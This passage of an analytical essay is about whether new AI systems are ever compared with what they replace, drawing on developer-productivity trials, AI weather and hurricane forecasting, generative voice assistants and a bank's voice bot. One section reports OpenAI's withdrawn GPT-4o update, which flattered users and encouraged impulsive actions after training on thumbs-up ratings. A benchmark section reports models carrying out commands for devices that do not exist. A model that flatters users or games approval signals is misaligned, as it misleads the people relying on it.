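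Another approach replaces the control arm with a language model's estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. In a note for METR (2026), Amy Deng applied this to 5,305 records of seven colleagues' sessions with Claude Code. The model estimated from a summary of each session how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time each person spent gave time savings factors between 1.5 and 13. Deng treats these figures as a soft upper limit. In the 34 cases used to check the model, it usually gave longer times than people did, and for one colleague, about 47% of the estimated time was for work that the person wouldn't have done without AI. Epoch AI, a research group, has since used the same approach on the public code of OpenAI's Codex.

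Randomised trials have continued, but not all include a group working without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, participants could not hold back tasks they would hate to do without AI. But the trial compared two AI models, so it measures progress since Opus 4.6, not the gain over working without AI.

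The most ambitious recent estimate has no control arm. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team studied internal data and interviewed staff. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the team had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how the team reached the figure.

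Nearly all later evidence points to a gain, and the tools are far stronger than those of early 2025, so the 19% slowdown is not a good description of AI coding tools today. But the size of the gain over working without AI is less certain than the size of the original slowdown, because no later study has had as good a control arm.

### When to run the comparison

In the spring of 2025, METR could still get developers to do half their tasks without AI. When it reported on the second trial a year later, it no longer trusted the results. A new tool therefore has to be compared with the old way of working before people depend on it, and preferably before a company makes it the default. Waiting also makes the comparison more expensive, because each task in the control arm takes more paid hours than the same task with AI, and the gap grows as the tools improve.

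Delaying a trial can also weaken the non-AI baseline. Becker and colleagues point out that people's skills without AI may fade as they use it more. A developer who works without AI after two years with an assistant may be slower than before, so the comparison would overstate the AI's advantage over the original way of working.

METR's first result measured early AI tools and was out of date within a year or so, so a company that had permanently rejected AI tools because of it would have made a mistake. One remedy, as with test generators, is to store results from people doing a fixed set of tasks without AI and reuse them as the baseline for each new model. Fixed tasks are less realistic than the ones developers choose for themselves, and later participants may differ from the original group, but researchers wouldn't have to keep finding developers willing to work without AI.

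Another remedy is to introduce the tool in stages. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 companies that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. They compared how each company's work changed after adoption with changes over the same period at other companies, which served as a control group. Both kinds of tool raised coding productivity, but software output rose by less. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, where reviewers took longer and sent more changes back for revision. The companies chose their own adoption dates, so early adopters may have differed from late ones in ways the method misses. A single company could avoid that problem by randomly choosing which teams get the tool first, but it would have to measure the difference before the last team switched.

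## Weather forecasting, where new models are scored against the old ones

Two weather models can forecast the temperature for the same day in the same town, and a thermometer reading then shows which was closer. Becker and colleagues couldn't make this kind of direct comparison, because they could never see how long a developer would have taken on the same task without AI. Weather agencies were already comparing models' forecasts against measurements before generative models appeared, so they had the scores, the archives and the habit of publishing results.

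### Computing the weather and sampling it

The established method is *numerical weather prediction*. A forecasting centre first combines observations from satellites, weather stations, balloons and aircraft into an *analysis*, its best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. A supercomputer then approximately solves the physical equations for how air, heat and moisture move, to step the weather forward on a global grid. Small errors in the starting state grow quickly, so centres run the model many times from slightly different starting points, producing a set of runs called an *ensemble*. If 15 of 50 runs produce rain over a town, the forecast is a 30% chance of rain. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading ensemble.

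Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, describe GenCast, a generative system they built at Google DeepMind. They trained it on reconstructions of the world's weather from 1979 to 2018. GenCast starts from random noise and gradually refines it into a plausible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead, given the weather now and 12 hours ago. It then treats its output as the current weather and repeats the process, taking 30 steps to make a 15-day forecast. Different noise produces a different forecast, so GenCast can generate an ensemble of forecasts. Each 15-day forecast takes about eight minutes on a single specialised chip.

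GenCast depends on a physics model, although the equations of physics aren't written into it. Both the reconstructions of past weather it learned from and the analysis of current conditions that starts each forecast come from systems built around such a model.

Developers trained many earlier AI models to produce a single forecast with the smallest possible average squared error. If a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of an island, that forecast is a weak storm smeared over both paths, which matches neither outcome. GenCast avoids this by sampling an ensemble of forecasts, each of which follows one path or the other.

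### How forecasters keep score

Forecasters often report a *skill score*, which compares a forecast's error with that of a reference forecast:

**skill = 1 − (error of the new forecast ÷ error of the reference)**

If a model misplaces a storm's centre by 80 km on average and the reference misplaces it by 100 km, the skill score is 1 − 80/100 = 0.2, or 20%. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast as accurate as the reference scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0.

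The US National Hurricane Center, part of the weather agency NOAA, compares its forecasts with deliberately crude baselines. Its baseline for a storm's track, CLIPER5, uses only the storm's motion and the behavior of past storms, not the surrounding weather. The errors of such baselines show how hard a season was to forecast (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*). In 2025 the center's five-day forecasts of wind speed in Atlantic storms were off by 20.4 knots on average, 50% more than in the previous five years. But the storms were unusually unpredictable, so the error of the wind-speed baseline grew by 90%. The center's skill, the percentage by which its error is smaller than the baseline's, therefore rose from 32% to 46%.

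A fixed baseline also guards against the biocreep that Schumi and Wittes describe in drug trials.

The same forecast can have very different skill scores, depending on the reference. In 2025, the two-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's hurricane model misplaced Atlantic storms by an average of 41.4 nautical miles (77 km). That error gives the model a skill score of 78% against the statistical model CLIPER5, 37% against ECMWF's physics model and 16% against the National Hurricane Center's official forecast.

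An ensemble needs a score that accounts for its spread, usually the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), where lower is better. For one place and time, it is the average distance between the forecasts and what happened, minus half the average distance between the forecasts. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 21 degrees. Forecasts of 18, 20 and 22 score about 0.8. Forecasts of 10, 20 and 30 score about 2.6 because they are too spread out. Three forecasts of 15 score 6 because each is 6 degrees off and there is no spread to subtract. On average, an ensemble gets its best score when its probabilities match the true ones.

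Forecasters also check whether the probabilities are *calibrated*. In a calibrated forecast, events with a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

### GenCast against the European ensemble

Price and colleagues compared GenCast with ECMWF's physics ensemble on 1,320 targets, each a combination of a weather variable, a height in the atmosphere and a lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). GenCast had a significantly better CRPS on 97.2% of them. Each ensemble had 50 forecasts, and the test year was 2019, which was not in GenCast's training data. The comparison amounts to 1,320 superiority tests, but far fewer are independent, because the temperature at one height is closely tied to the temperature at the next.

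Two features of the comparison may have helped GenCast. Price and colleagues scored each system against its own best estimate of the actual weather, which for GenCast came from the same dataset as its training data. They also compared GenCast with the physics ensemble's raw output, although most weather services apply statistical corrections before they issue a forecast.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) started a version of GenCast and a newer Google model, WeatherNext 2, from ECMWF's analysis and scored every forecast against the same data. They also included a statistically corrected version of the physics ensemble. For temperatures over land in 2022, three days ahead, GenCast's CRPS was 17% better than the raw physics ensemble's, WeatherNext 2's was 25% better, and the corrected ensemble's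 was 14% better. GenCast's advantage over the corrected ensemble was therefore only 3% or 4%, and WeatherNext 2's was about 13%. Most of GenCast's lead came from comparing it with the raw ensemble, which few services would publish.

### What ECMWF and NOAA now run

ECMWF put its first AI model, which makes one forecast at a time, into daily operation in February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reports that the model outperforms physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy. In July 2025 ECMWF added AIFS ENS, an AI ensemble of 51 forecasts. ECMWF runs both alongside its physics-based model.

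*AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) compares ECMWF's AI and physics ensembles over a year that ended in February 2025. The AI ensemble was up to 25% better at forecasting conditions above the ground, but worse on temperature at about 16 km up. Against weather station measurements, it was better on temperature at every lead time and on rainfall for the first half of the forecast period, but worse on wind speed.

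NOAA followed in December 2025. According to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026), NOAA's AI ensemble of 31 forecasts needs 9% of the computing power of the physics ensemble and extends forecast skill by 18 to 24 hours, which makes a five-day forecast about as good as a four-day one used to be. NOAA also runs a hybrid system that pools the AI and physics forecasts into an ensemble of 62. According to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), the hybrid consistently beat both the AI-only and the physics-only ensemble. These are early results from NOAA's own tests.

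ECMWF still needs its physics system because its AI model, AIFS ENS, starts each forecast from the physics system's estimate of the current weather, according to ECMWF's notes on the 2026 version. ECMWF is still developing the physics system and upgraded both in the same 2026 release.

Running an AI forecast alongside a physics forecast uses about 0.1% more energy than running the physics forecast alone, according to ECMWF. The centre gives up the savings it would make by retiring the physics model, but it can compare every later AI model with the physics model.

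### The 2025 and 2026 hurricane seasons

The National Hurricane Center and its partners tested the new AI tools before using them for any operational decision, according to a National Weather Service Q&A page. The center then scored them by the same rules as every other model. It compares models only on identical sets of forecasts and uses only runs that were available in time for forecasters to act on. The table shows average track errors in 2025, in nautical miles.

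| | Atlantic, 3 days ahead | Atlantic, 5 days ahead | Eastern Pacific, 3 days ahead | Eastern Pacific, 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 66.5 | 173.1 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| Official forecast | 81.4 | 168.5 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| ECMWF physics model | 102.7 | 174.5 | 71.0 | 136.1 |
| US physics model (GFS) | 128.6 | 362.3 | 78.2 | 159.1 |
| CLIPER5 baseline | 293.5 | 428.8 | 230.9 | 403.7 |
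| Number of forecasts | 103 | 59 | 87 | 49 |

DeepMind's model had the smallest error of the five in three of the four columns. For Atlantic forecasts five days ahead, its error matched that of ECMWF's physics model and was less than half that of the American one. As with symptom checkers, whether the new tool looks better can depend on which existing tool it is compared with.

The five-day samples are also small, and successive forecasts of one storm tend to share the same error. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer result from a larger sample of storms worldwide from 2023 and 2024. The model's average five-day track error was 230 km, against 370 km for ECMWF's physics ensemble, which is a skill score of 0.38.

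The hurricane center's official forecast is no longer a baseline without AI, because its forecasters began using DeepMind's model during the 2025 season. METR lost its control arm in a similar way when developers refused to work without AI. The hurricane center can still use the physics models and CLIPER5 as baselines, since they do not change when forecasters adopt a new tool.

The center published its 2025 report in March, so the full report on 2026 should appear next spring. Preliminary figures up to 6 September come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, by his figures, DeepMind's track errors at five days were up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's, and the two were about equally accurate on wind speed.

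In October, Hurricane Isaias struck the Florida panhandle. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes a preliminary analysis by the weather company HurriLab, which found that the European and American physics ensembles predicted landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. One storm is weak evidence, but the result fits the pattern of both seasons.

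The people who score the model partly overlap with those who built it. Cangialosi, Martinez, Franklin and HurriLab's founder all co-wrote the paper with Alet and colleagues. This overlap matters less than it would for Google's accuracy tests of AI Overviews, because the center publishes its rules and error tables.

### Where the AI models still fall short

A storm's wind speed is harder for these models to forecast than its track. Most global AI models learn from data on a grid with points about 28 km apart, which is too coarse to show the strongest winds near a hurricane's centre, so they underestimate those winds. Alet and colleagues addressed this by also training DeepMind's model on records of nearly 5,000 past storms. In the 2025 Atlantic season, it matched the official forecast's wind-speed error of 14.6 knots three days ahead. But in the eastern Pacific, its five-day error was 16.7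 knots, while HAFS, a physics model specialised for hurricanes, averaged 12.0.

Local 10 reports that ECMWF's AI model forecast wind speeds for 2025 storms less accurately than a simple estimate from past storms. The physics model it runs beside had little or no skill either, so the AI model was not much worse than its direct predecessor. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the AI model's error to about a third of its previous size in the centre's own tests on 2025 storms, but the correction doesn't yet cover the ensemble.

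The best results on wind speed come from combining models. Alet and colleagues added DeepMind's model to an average of the center's existing models, and the error fell by about 6%. They take this as evidence that physics models still contribute substantially.

Extreme rain is another weakness. When Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to the southern Alps in April 2025, both ECMWF ensembles predicted too little, and the AI ensemble seemed to miss by more. Lang and Magnusson think its coarser grid is a likely reason.

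Researchers disagree most sharply about record-breaking weather. Zhongwei Zhang and others concluded in 2026 that physics models predict record heat, cold and wind better than AI models do. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues then compared three AI models with ECMWF's physics model on the same cases in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026). The ranking depended on how they scored the forecasts. The physics model tended to do best when they counted only the cases where a record occurred, but the AI models generally did better when they also counted false alarms.

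Scoring only the days with records rewards someone who predicts a record every day, a problem statisticians call the *forecaster's dilemma*. Scores that count false alarms can be biased too, since one that Biegert and colleagues used can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, which favours cautious models. In their test, the AI models mostly failed by missing records, and the physics model by predicting records that never came. Which is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as it did with wrong answers in search.

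Those AI models gave single forecasts, which tend towards the average and so rarely predict records. Wessel and colleagues instead tested ensembles on record heat. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than anything in the raw physics ensemble, compared with 11% to 21% for GenCast and 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. The corrected physics ensemble did as well as the AI models, at 9% to 16%, but partly by predicting records too often. Only about 72 records occurred for every 100 it forecast, compared with 94 to 97 for the AI models. The study covers only heat in a single year, so it doesn't show how the models compare on cold or wind.

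AI forecasts can also change a lot from one run to the next. When Hurricane Lowell sideswiped Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's average track error was well below the official forecast's. But DeepMind's predicted track jumped around, while the center's forecasters moved theirs steadily east. Franklin judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Officials deciding whether to evacuate an island may reasonably prefer the steadier forecast, even if its average error is larger.

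### What search, triage and coding lack

Comparing new models with old ones is routine in weather forecasting because the actual weather is known within days, agencies publish the scores, and the organizations doing the scoring don't depend on selling the new model. ECMWF and NOAA have some stake in the AI models they built, but governments fund both agencies regardless of which model wins. The National Hurricane Center published tables showing that a Google model beat the center's own forecasters. It also reported missing both of its 2025 federal accuracy targets for Atlantic storms, by 1.4 nautical miles on track and 3.7 knots on wind speed.

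Search has none of these advantages. A wrong date in an AI Overview goes uncorrected until somebody checks it, Google has published no accuracy rate for Overviews or snippets, and Google evaluates its own product.

In medical triage, England's National Health Service could score chatbots against older tools, since it runs its own symptom checker and has no chatbot to sell. But it would often have no correct answer to score against, because someone who recovers at home leaves no record of whether the advice was sound.

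Software evaluation is closer to weather forecasting. A compiler checks code in seconds, researchers outside the AI companies run many of the comparisons, and some publish their test software. But a security flaw can go unnoticed for years, and nobody reruns the old scanners alongside the new models every season, as the hurricane center does with storm forecasts. Coding assistants are harder to test because the result also depends on the person using them.

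A health service could still run both systems side by side, as weather forecasters do. It could give a chatbot the symptoms that people enter into the service's existing checker, without showing them the chatbot's advice, and follow up the cases where the two disagree. This would score both tools on the same real cases before anyone relied on the chatbot, though it would not test how well the chatbot questions a patient.

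## Voice assistants and other launches made without the comparison

A company could test a new voice assistant by giving it and the old one the same spoken commands and counting how often each set the right timer or switched on the right light. Amazon and Google are both replacing command-based assistants with generative ones, and neither has published such a count. Most of the public evidence comes from journalists who tried the new assistants at home.

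The older assistants match templates, as Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech explained to Jennifer Pattison Tuohy of the Verge for *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025, republished by Digitpatrox). The software looks for a keyword, such as "play", followed by one of a few kinds of word. If nothing fits, it replies that it can't help. A language model interprets whatever the person said and writes a *function call*, a line of code that operates the lamp or the music service. The call has to be exactly right, and because the model's output varies, the same command may work one day and fail the next.

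### Alexa+

Amazon demonstrated an Alexa built on a language model in the autumn of 2023, when Dave Limp, then its head of devices, chatted with it on stage about his favourite football team (Fortune, 2024). Customers did not begin to get the new version, Alexa+, until March 2025, and Amazon opened it to everyone in the United States in February 2026.

Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president who oversees Alexa, explained why the new version was hard to build to Kevin Roose of the New York Times, whose review appeared in The Star as *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (2025). Amazon had programmed the old Alexa's features one by one with fixed rules, and had to rebuild many of them. In an early internal demonstration, the new version took more than 30 seconds to play a song. It could also answer a request for a ten-minute timer with an essay on the history of kitchen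 timers. Amazon solved these problems by combining more than 70 models with a system that sends each request to the most suitable one.

Roose mostly used the old Alexa for music, timers and the weather, and thought it did these well. In August 2025 he found that the new version was more fun to talk to and could set three timers from one request, but was worse than the old one at some basic tasks. It didn't respond when he asked it to cancel an alarm, which the old Alexa had done hundreds of times. He went back to the old version. Tuohy kept the new one, but it often failed to run the coffee-machine routine she had set up, and gave a different reason almost every time.

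Dan Wroclawski, who used Alexa+ from October 2025, judged it more favourably in Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025). He could ask for "the light over the sink" without remembering the lamp's exact name. The new assistant also understood his five-year-old son, which the old one had failed to do because of the boy's pauses and repeated words. But for weeks Alexa+ did not recognise a motorised curtain that Apple's much simpler Siri operated flawlessly.

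Roose and Wroclawski disagree partly because they had different baselines. Roose's old Alexa worked well, while Wroclawski's had become so unreliable that he had started moving his home to another system. It is easier for a new assistant to improve on an old one that its maker has neglected. Neither man counted failures, and people tend to remember a missed alarm better than the alarms that rang.

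Amazon's published evidence is about usage. Amazon (2026) reports that customers interact with Alexa+ more than twice as much as before, and an earlier company statement reported three times the purchases and five times the recipe requests. These figures suggest that people found new uses for the assistant, but interactions would also double if people had to give every command twice, and Amazon doesn't explain whether it counts repeats. It gives no failure rate for timers, alarms or lights on either version. Amazon also said that few early customers went back to the old Alexa, which is better evidence of preference, though it published no number.

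Alexa+ was free to all Amazon Prime subscribers by October 2026, according to *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026). Amazon has kept improving it, and *Alexa+ just got a major free update* (Wilmot, 2026) describes a July update to its smart-home controls. Some complaints have not changed. In *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (mobiFlip, 2026), published in November, the German writer Martin Thalberg says that when he named a lamp and a brightness, Alexa+ tried to turn up the heating. He too went back to the old version, after a week in early access.

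### Gemini for Home

Google began replacing Google Assistant with Gemini for Home on its home speakers and displays in autumn 2025. Tuohy writes that Assistant, like the old Alexa, nearly always turned on the lights if the user said the device's exact name.

Google's fixes show what went wrong over the following year. In September 2026 it repaired problems with setting alarms and adding items to lists (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations*). *Gemini acting funny?* (Diaz, 2026) covered a large patch in late October, after the assistant had been working poorly for a while. Two weeks later, *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* (Keverenge, 2026) still described lights and timers as recurring problems. Another update in late November sped up common commands and fixed a fault in stopping music (*Gemini for Home gets faster responses,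 smoother chats, and fixes*, 2026).

Opinion then began to improve. Steele (2026), in *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users*, describes a year of mostly complaints, followed by praise from people who had switched reluctantly and were surprised at how fast the lights responded. In December, Grush (2026), in *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*, judged that even Google's oldest speakers had improved dramatically since the November updates. But one cheap smart plug stopped working, and a JBL speaker stayed on a limited version of Assistant that understood him less often than before. He advises Sonos speaker owners to wait, because switching can break the speakers' special commands.

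Google claimed, without giving figures, that AI Overviews were as accurate as featured snippets. It does not appear to have made a similar claim comparing Gemini for Home with Assistant. Its update notes list the kinds of faults it fixed, such as problems with alarms, but not how often alarms had failed or whether they now fail less often than Assistant's did.

A household that upgrades also cannot go back, and it must upgrade all its devices together. Google has moved phones off Assistant. It will retire Assistant on home devices on 2 August 2027, according to a company notice quoted by Schenck (2026) in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*.

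### Apple's postponed Siri

In June 2024 Apple announced a more personal Siri that would draw on a user's messages and emails and carry out tasks inside apps, and it advertised these features with that autumn's iPhones. In March 2025 it postponed them and kept the existing Siri. Bloomberg reported that month that a senior Apple manager had told the Siri team the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Craig Federighi, who leads Apple's software engineering, later said in interviews that the company had a working version but it was not reliable enough to release.

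The Siri delay is the only one of the three cases in which a reliability figure became public, and that figure seems to have driven the decision. It covers the new features and not the tasks Siri already did, so it doesn't compare the two systems. Siri still sets timers and opens Wroclawski's curtain while Apple rebuilds it, but it has fallen far behind its rivals in conversation. The delay embarrassed Apple considerably, and customers sued over the advertisements. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would help power the new Siri, which they expected that year.

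### Xiaomi's test against its own rules

At least one large company has tested a language model against the rule-based system it was meant to replace, and published the result. Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and home devices, has an app for controlling lights, curtains and air conditioners in ordinary language. The old system matched the words of a command to device names, room names and functions. Han, Zhang and colleagues (*MiCU*, 2026) trained a small language model on 50,000 examples made from device specifications and user logs, and tested it on about 9,000 real, hand-labelled commands.

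| Share of test commands handled correctly | Rules | Best general model | Xiaomi's trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All commands | 66.3% | 74.6% | 94.6% |
| Finding the right light | 61.4% | 76.7% | 89.8% |
| Finding the right curtain | 71.9% | 51.2% | 93.3% |
| Choosing the action for a light | 73.0% | 50.8% | 87.0% |
| Choosing the action for an air conditioner | 30.0% | 68.0% | 92.0% |

Only three of the eight general models, GPT-4o and two from DeepSeek, beat the rules overall, and they did much worse than the rules on some of the most common tasks. They were better at working out which light a person meant but worse at choosing what to do with it. This pattern would explain why reviewers found the new assistants both cleverer and less dependable. The test predates the models of late 2026, so the size of the gap is probably out of date.

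Xiaomi then ran both systems in the live app for a week, with half the traffic going to each. Users corrected the rule-based system's choice 4.16% of the time and the model's 2.59% of the time. With about 1.7 million page views a day, the difference can't be chance. Corrections miss people who give up and walk to the switch, so the researchers also had experts check 570 complex commands from each side. The rule-based system was 47.1% accurate on these and the model 78.3%. The model took over all the traffic only after these tests.

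Some of the researchers work for Xiaomi, which had an interest in a good result, but they measured the right thing against the right existing tool before retiring that tool. Amazon and Google may have run similar tests privately.

Han and colleagues' model also shows how much work a replacement can take. A general model tends to act when it should ask or refuse. In a smart-home benchmark called *MIST* (2026), the smallest of Google's Gemini 2.5 models failed to ask a question for 93.3% of ambiguous requests, compared with 10.6% for the largest, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But when a person named a device that didn't exist, every model in the family got it wrong more than 70% of the time, often by trying to carry out the command anyway. Thalberg writes that he preferred the old Alexa's admission that it couldn't help. A wrong guess may turn up the heating, which a refusal would have left alone.

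### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot to handle incoming calls that people had been answering. That August, Australia's ABC News and others reported that the bank said the bot had cut the number of calls by 2,000 a week.

The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones to keep up. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised to the staff. It conceded that its assessment had not adequately considered all the relevant factors and that the jobs were not redundant.

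Both accounts of the calls could be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff took 50,000 calls a week before the bot launched, and demand then rose to 55,000 for unrelated reasons. If the bot dealt with 2,000 of these, staff would still have taken 53,000, more than before. A before-and-after count can't separate the bot's effect from the change in demand, and callers who gave up can be counted as callers who got help. The bank could have randomly assigned callers to the bot or a person for a few weeks, then counted how many in each group called again about the same problem.

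Neither the bank nor the union seems to have published weekly call figures, so it is unclear from this case how well the bot worked. The bank has admitted that it based its decision to cut the jobs on an inadequate assessment.

### The GPT-4o update

A control arm is not enough if the test measures only what people like. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

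The comparison here was between a GPT-4o update and an earlier version of the model, not between an AI system and a non-AI tool. The case is included because OpenAI published an unusually frank account of the decision, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, which looked good, and gave the update to a small share of users in a randomised test, who seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked with the model, and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the automated tests used for launch decisions measured sycophancy, so there was no score to weigh against the favourable ones. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

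The same preference had probably entered the model during training. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, and believed that this weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. If so, the user test was partly measuring the quality that training had just increased. People in the SUV experiment also gave higher ratings to the tool that misled them, but the researchers there could check the answers against a key.

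OpenAI responded by changing its launch rules. It promised to treat behavioural problems, such as unreliability and deception, as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good.

### What the record shows about incentives

Companies know how to compare a new product with the tool it replaces, but they sometimes release the product without doing so. Documents and published figures support some of the usual explanations better than others.

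Companies often set out to increase AI use itself. Amazon's figures for Alexa+ count conversations and purchases. Some managers also require their staff to use AI. In a memo he published in April 2025, Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, called AI use a baseline expectation for all staff and added questions about it to performance reviews. Teams that wanted more people or money first had to show why AI could not do the work, which put the burden of proof on the non-AI option. The memo concerns how staff work, so it is only indirect evidence about products. But a company that measures success by adoption has little reason to find out whether the old way was better.

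Amazon has a more direct, financial reason to skip the comparison. Ars Technica's *Alexa’s survival hinges on you buying more expensive Amazon devices* (2025) reports that people mostly use the old Alexa for simple tasks such as timers and weather, which earn Amazon nothing. Testing reliability on those tasks could show that the old Alexa was better at a job Amazon had no commercial reason to keep doing well.

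Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, also expressed a fear of falling behind on a call with investors in July 2024, when he described the risk of investing too little in AI as dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. He was talking about spending on infrastructure, not about releasing products before they were ready.

Retiring the old tool removes the chance to compare, whatever the motive. METR lost its control arm to developers' refusals, but Google will remove the non-AI tool itself. After 2 August 2027, nobody outside the company will be able to give Assistant and Gemini for Home the same command. Google says it wants one voice assistant on all its devices, and maintaining two is expensive, so the retirement doesn't by itself show that Google wants to avoid a test.

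Cost only partly explains why companies launch without this comparison. A control arm of skilled people is expensive, as METR's was at $150 an hour. But a company that already runs both versions of its software can compare them by splitting its traffic, as Xiaomi did for one week.

There is also good evidence that the harm often falls on people who had no part in the decision. Websites lose clicks when a search produces an AI Overview. Commonwealth Bank staff nearly lost their jobs because of an untested claim. A household that oversleeps because an alarm failed has no way to recover its losses from Amazon.

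### What commentators infer

It is harder to show that any of these pressures caused a particular launch. M.G. Siegler, a technology commentator, worried that Amazon was rushing out Alexa+ to beat Google, but he was guessing at Amazon's motive. The wait between the 2023 demonstration and the first release in 2025 suggests that Amazon was not simply in a hurry.

Dhruv Jain of the University of Michigan, who has found the newer assistants less reliable in his own research, told Tuohy that technology companies have always released products quickly, collected data and improved them. He said users struggle with the product for a few years as a result. Tuohy concluded from her interviews that making the new assistants do what the old ones did would take a lot of dull work, and that most companies would rather work on something more exciting and profitable. Both explanations fit the public facts,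 but neither comes from anyone at Amazon or Google.

The evidence that companies reward teams for launches comes mostly from former employees' accounts. In *Why I Quit Google to Work for Myself* (2018), Michael Lynch describes improving an existing system, being refused promotion, and then choosing projects by how they would look to a promotion committee. His account covers one engineer's experience, years before the current assistants. Many people in the industry tell similar stories, but a study linking promotion rules to untested replacements would need personnel records that companies keep private.

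Secondhand reports can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. In August 2026 the news site Forkast wrote that independent assessments had reached the same negative verdict on the new assistants, citing Consumer Reports on buggy controls. But Wroclawski's complaint was about the controls in Amazon's phone app, and he called Alexa+ itself a much better assistant.

### The companies' case

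The companies' best argument is that the new assistants do things the old ones never could. When Tuohy says she wants a room dimmer and warmer, Alexa+ adjusts both the lights and the thermostat. Despite the problem with the coffee machine, she named it her smart-home software pick of the year. Fortune (2025) found Alexa+ vastly better at conversation than the original Alexa. Jain doubts that a language model will ever match the old systems' accuracy on simple commands, but asks whether high accuracy plus a wider range of abilities might still be worth more.

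Whether the new assistant is better depends on how much harm a failed command does. Suppose a household gives 100 simple commands a week. The old assistant gets 98 right and the new one 95, but the new one also does ten useful things that the old one couldn't. If each success counts as 1 and each failure as −L, as in the search example, the old assistant is worth 98 − 2L and the new one 105 − 5L, so the new one is better if L is less than about 2.3. L could plausibly be that low for playing a song or switching on a lamp, but not for a medication reminder or the alarm before an early flight, so the household might prefer fixed rules for reminders and alarms and the language model for the rest.

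The old assistants also failed often. *VoiceAlign* (2026) reports that 26.9% of commands failed in a study of Voice Control, an older command system. More than a third of those failures happened because people had not used the exact wording the software required. Adding a layer that reworded commands before passing them on cut the failure rate to 13.7%. This supports the case for better language understanding and suggests that a company can add it without discarding the old system.

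The second argument is that some faults appear only in use. No laboratory has every combination of speaker, plug and accent, and testers could easily miss a failure like the one with Grush's smart plug. Amazon ran its early-access programme for about a year before the general release and let people go back to the old version, which is a reasonable way to find faults. It would have been better if Amazon had also counted how often the same commands failed on the old version, as Xiaomi did while real people were using both.

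The third argument is that these systems improve rapidly, and Gemini for Home is a good example. A verdict from its first months would be badly out of date by December 2026. But Google took about a year to reach that point, and the faults it was fixing included problems with alarms, timers and lights, which Assistant already handled. The improvement doesn't show whether Gemini for Home has overtaken Assistant.

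Google has about eight months left with both assistants running. If Assistant fails on 5% of commands, ruling out a rise of one percentage point in the failure rate would take about 7,450 commands for each system, by the formula for separate samples. At 20 commands a day per household, 54 households per assistant could supply them in a week. Failures tend to cluster in homes with awkward devices, so a few hundred households would be safer. Google could recruit them from people who have not yet upgraded, as long as it asks before August.

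## The US federal rule on comparing AI with existing processes, and whether to extend it

Amazon and Google could replace their voice assistants without publishing a comparison because no law required one. US federal agencies have slightly less freedom. Since April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and operations, has required any agency that wants to base important decisions about people on AI to weigh the expected benefits against its existing process.

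### The 2024 and 2025 memos

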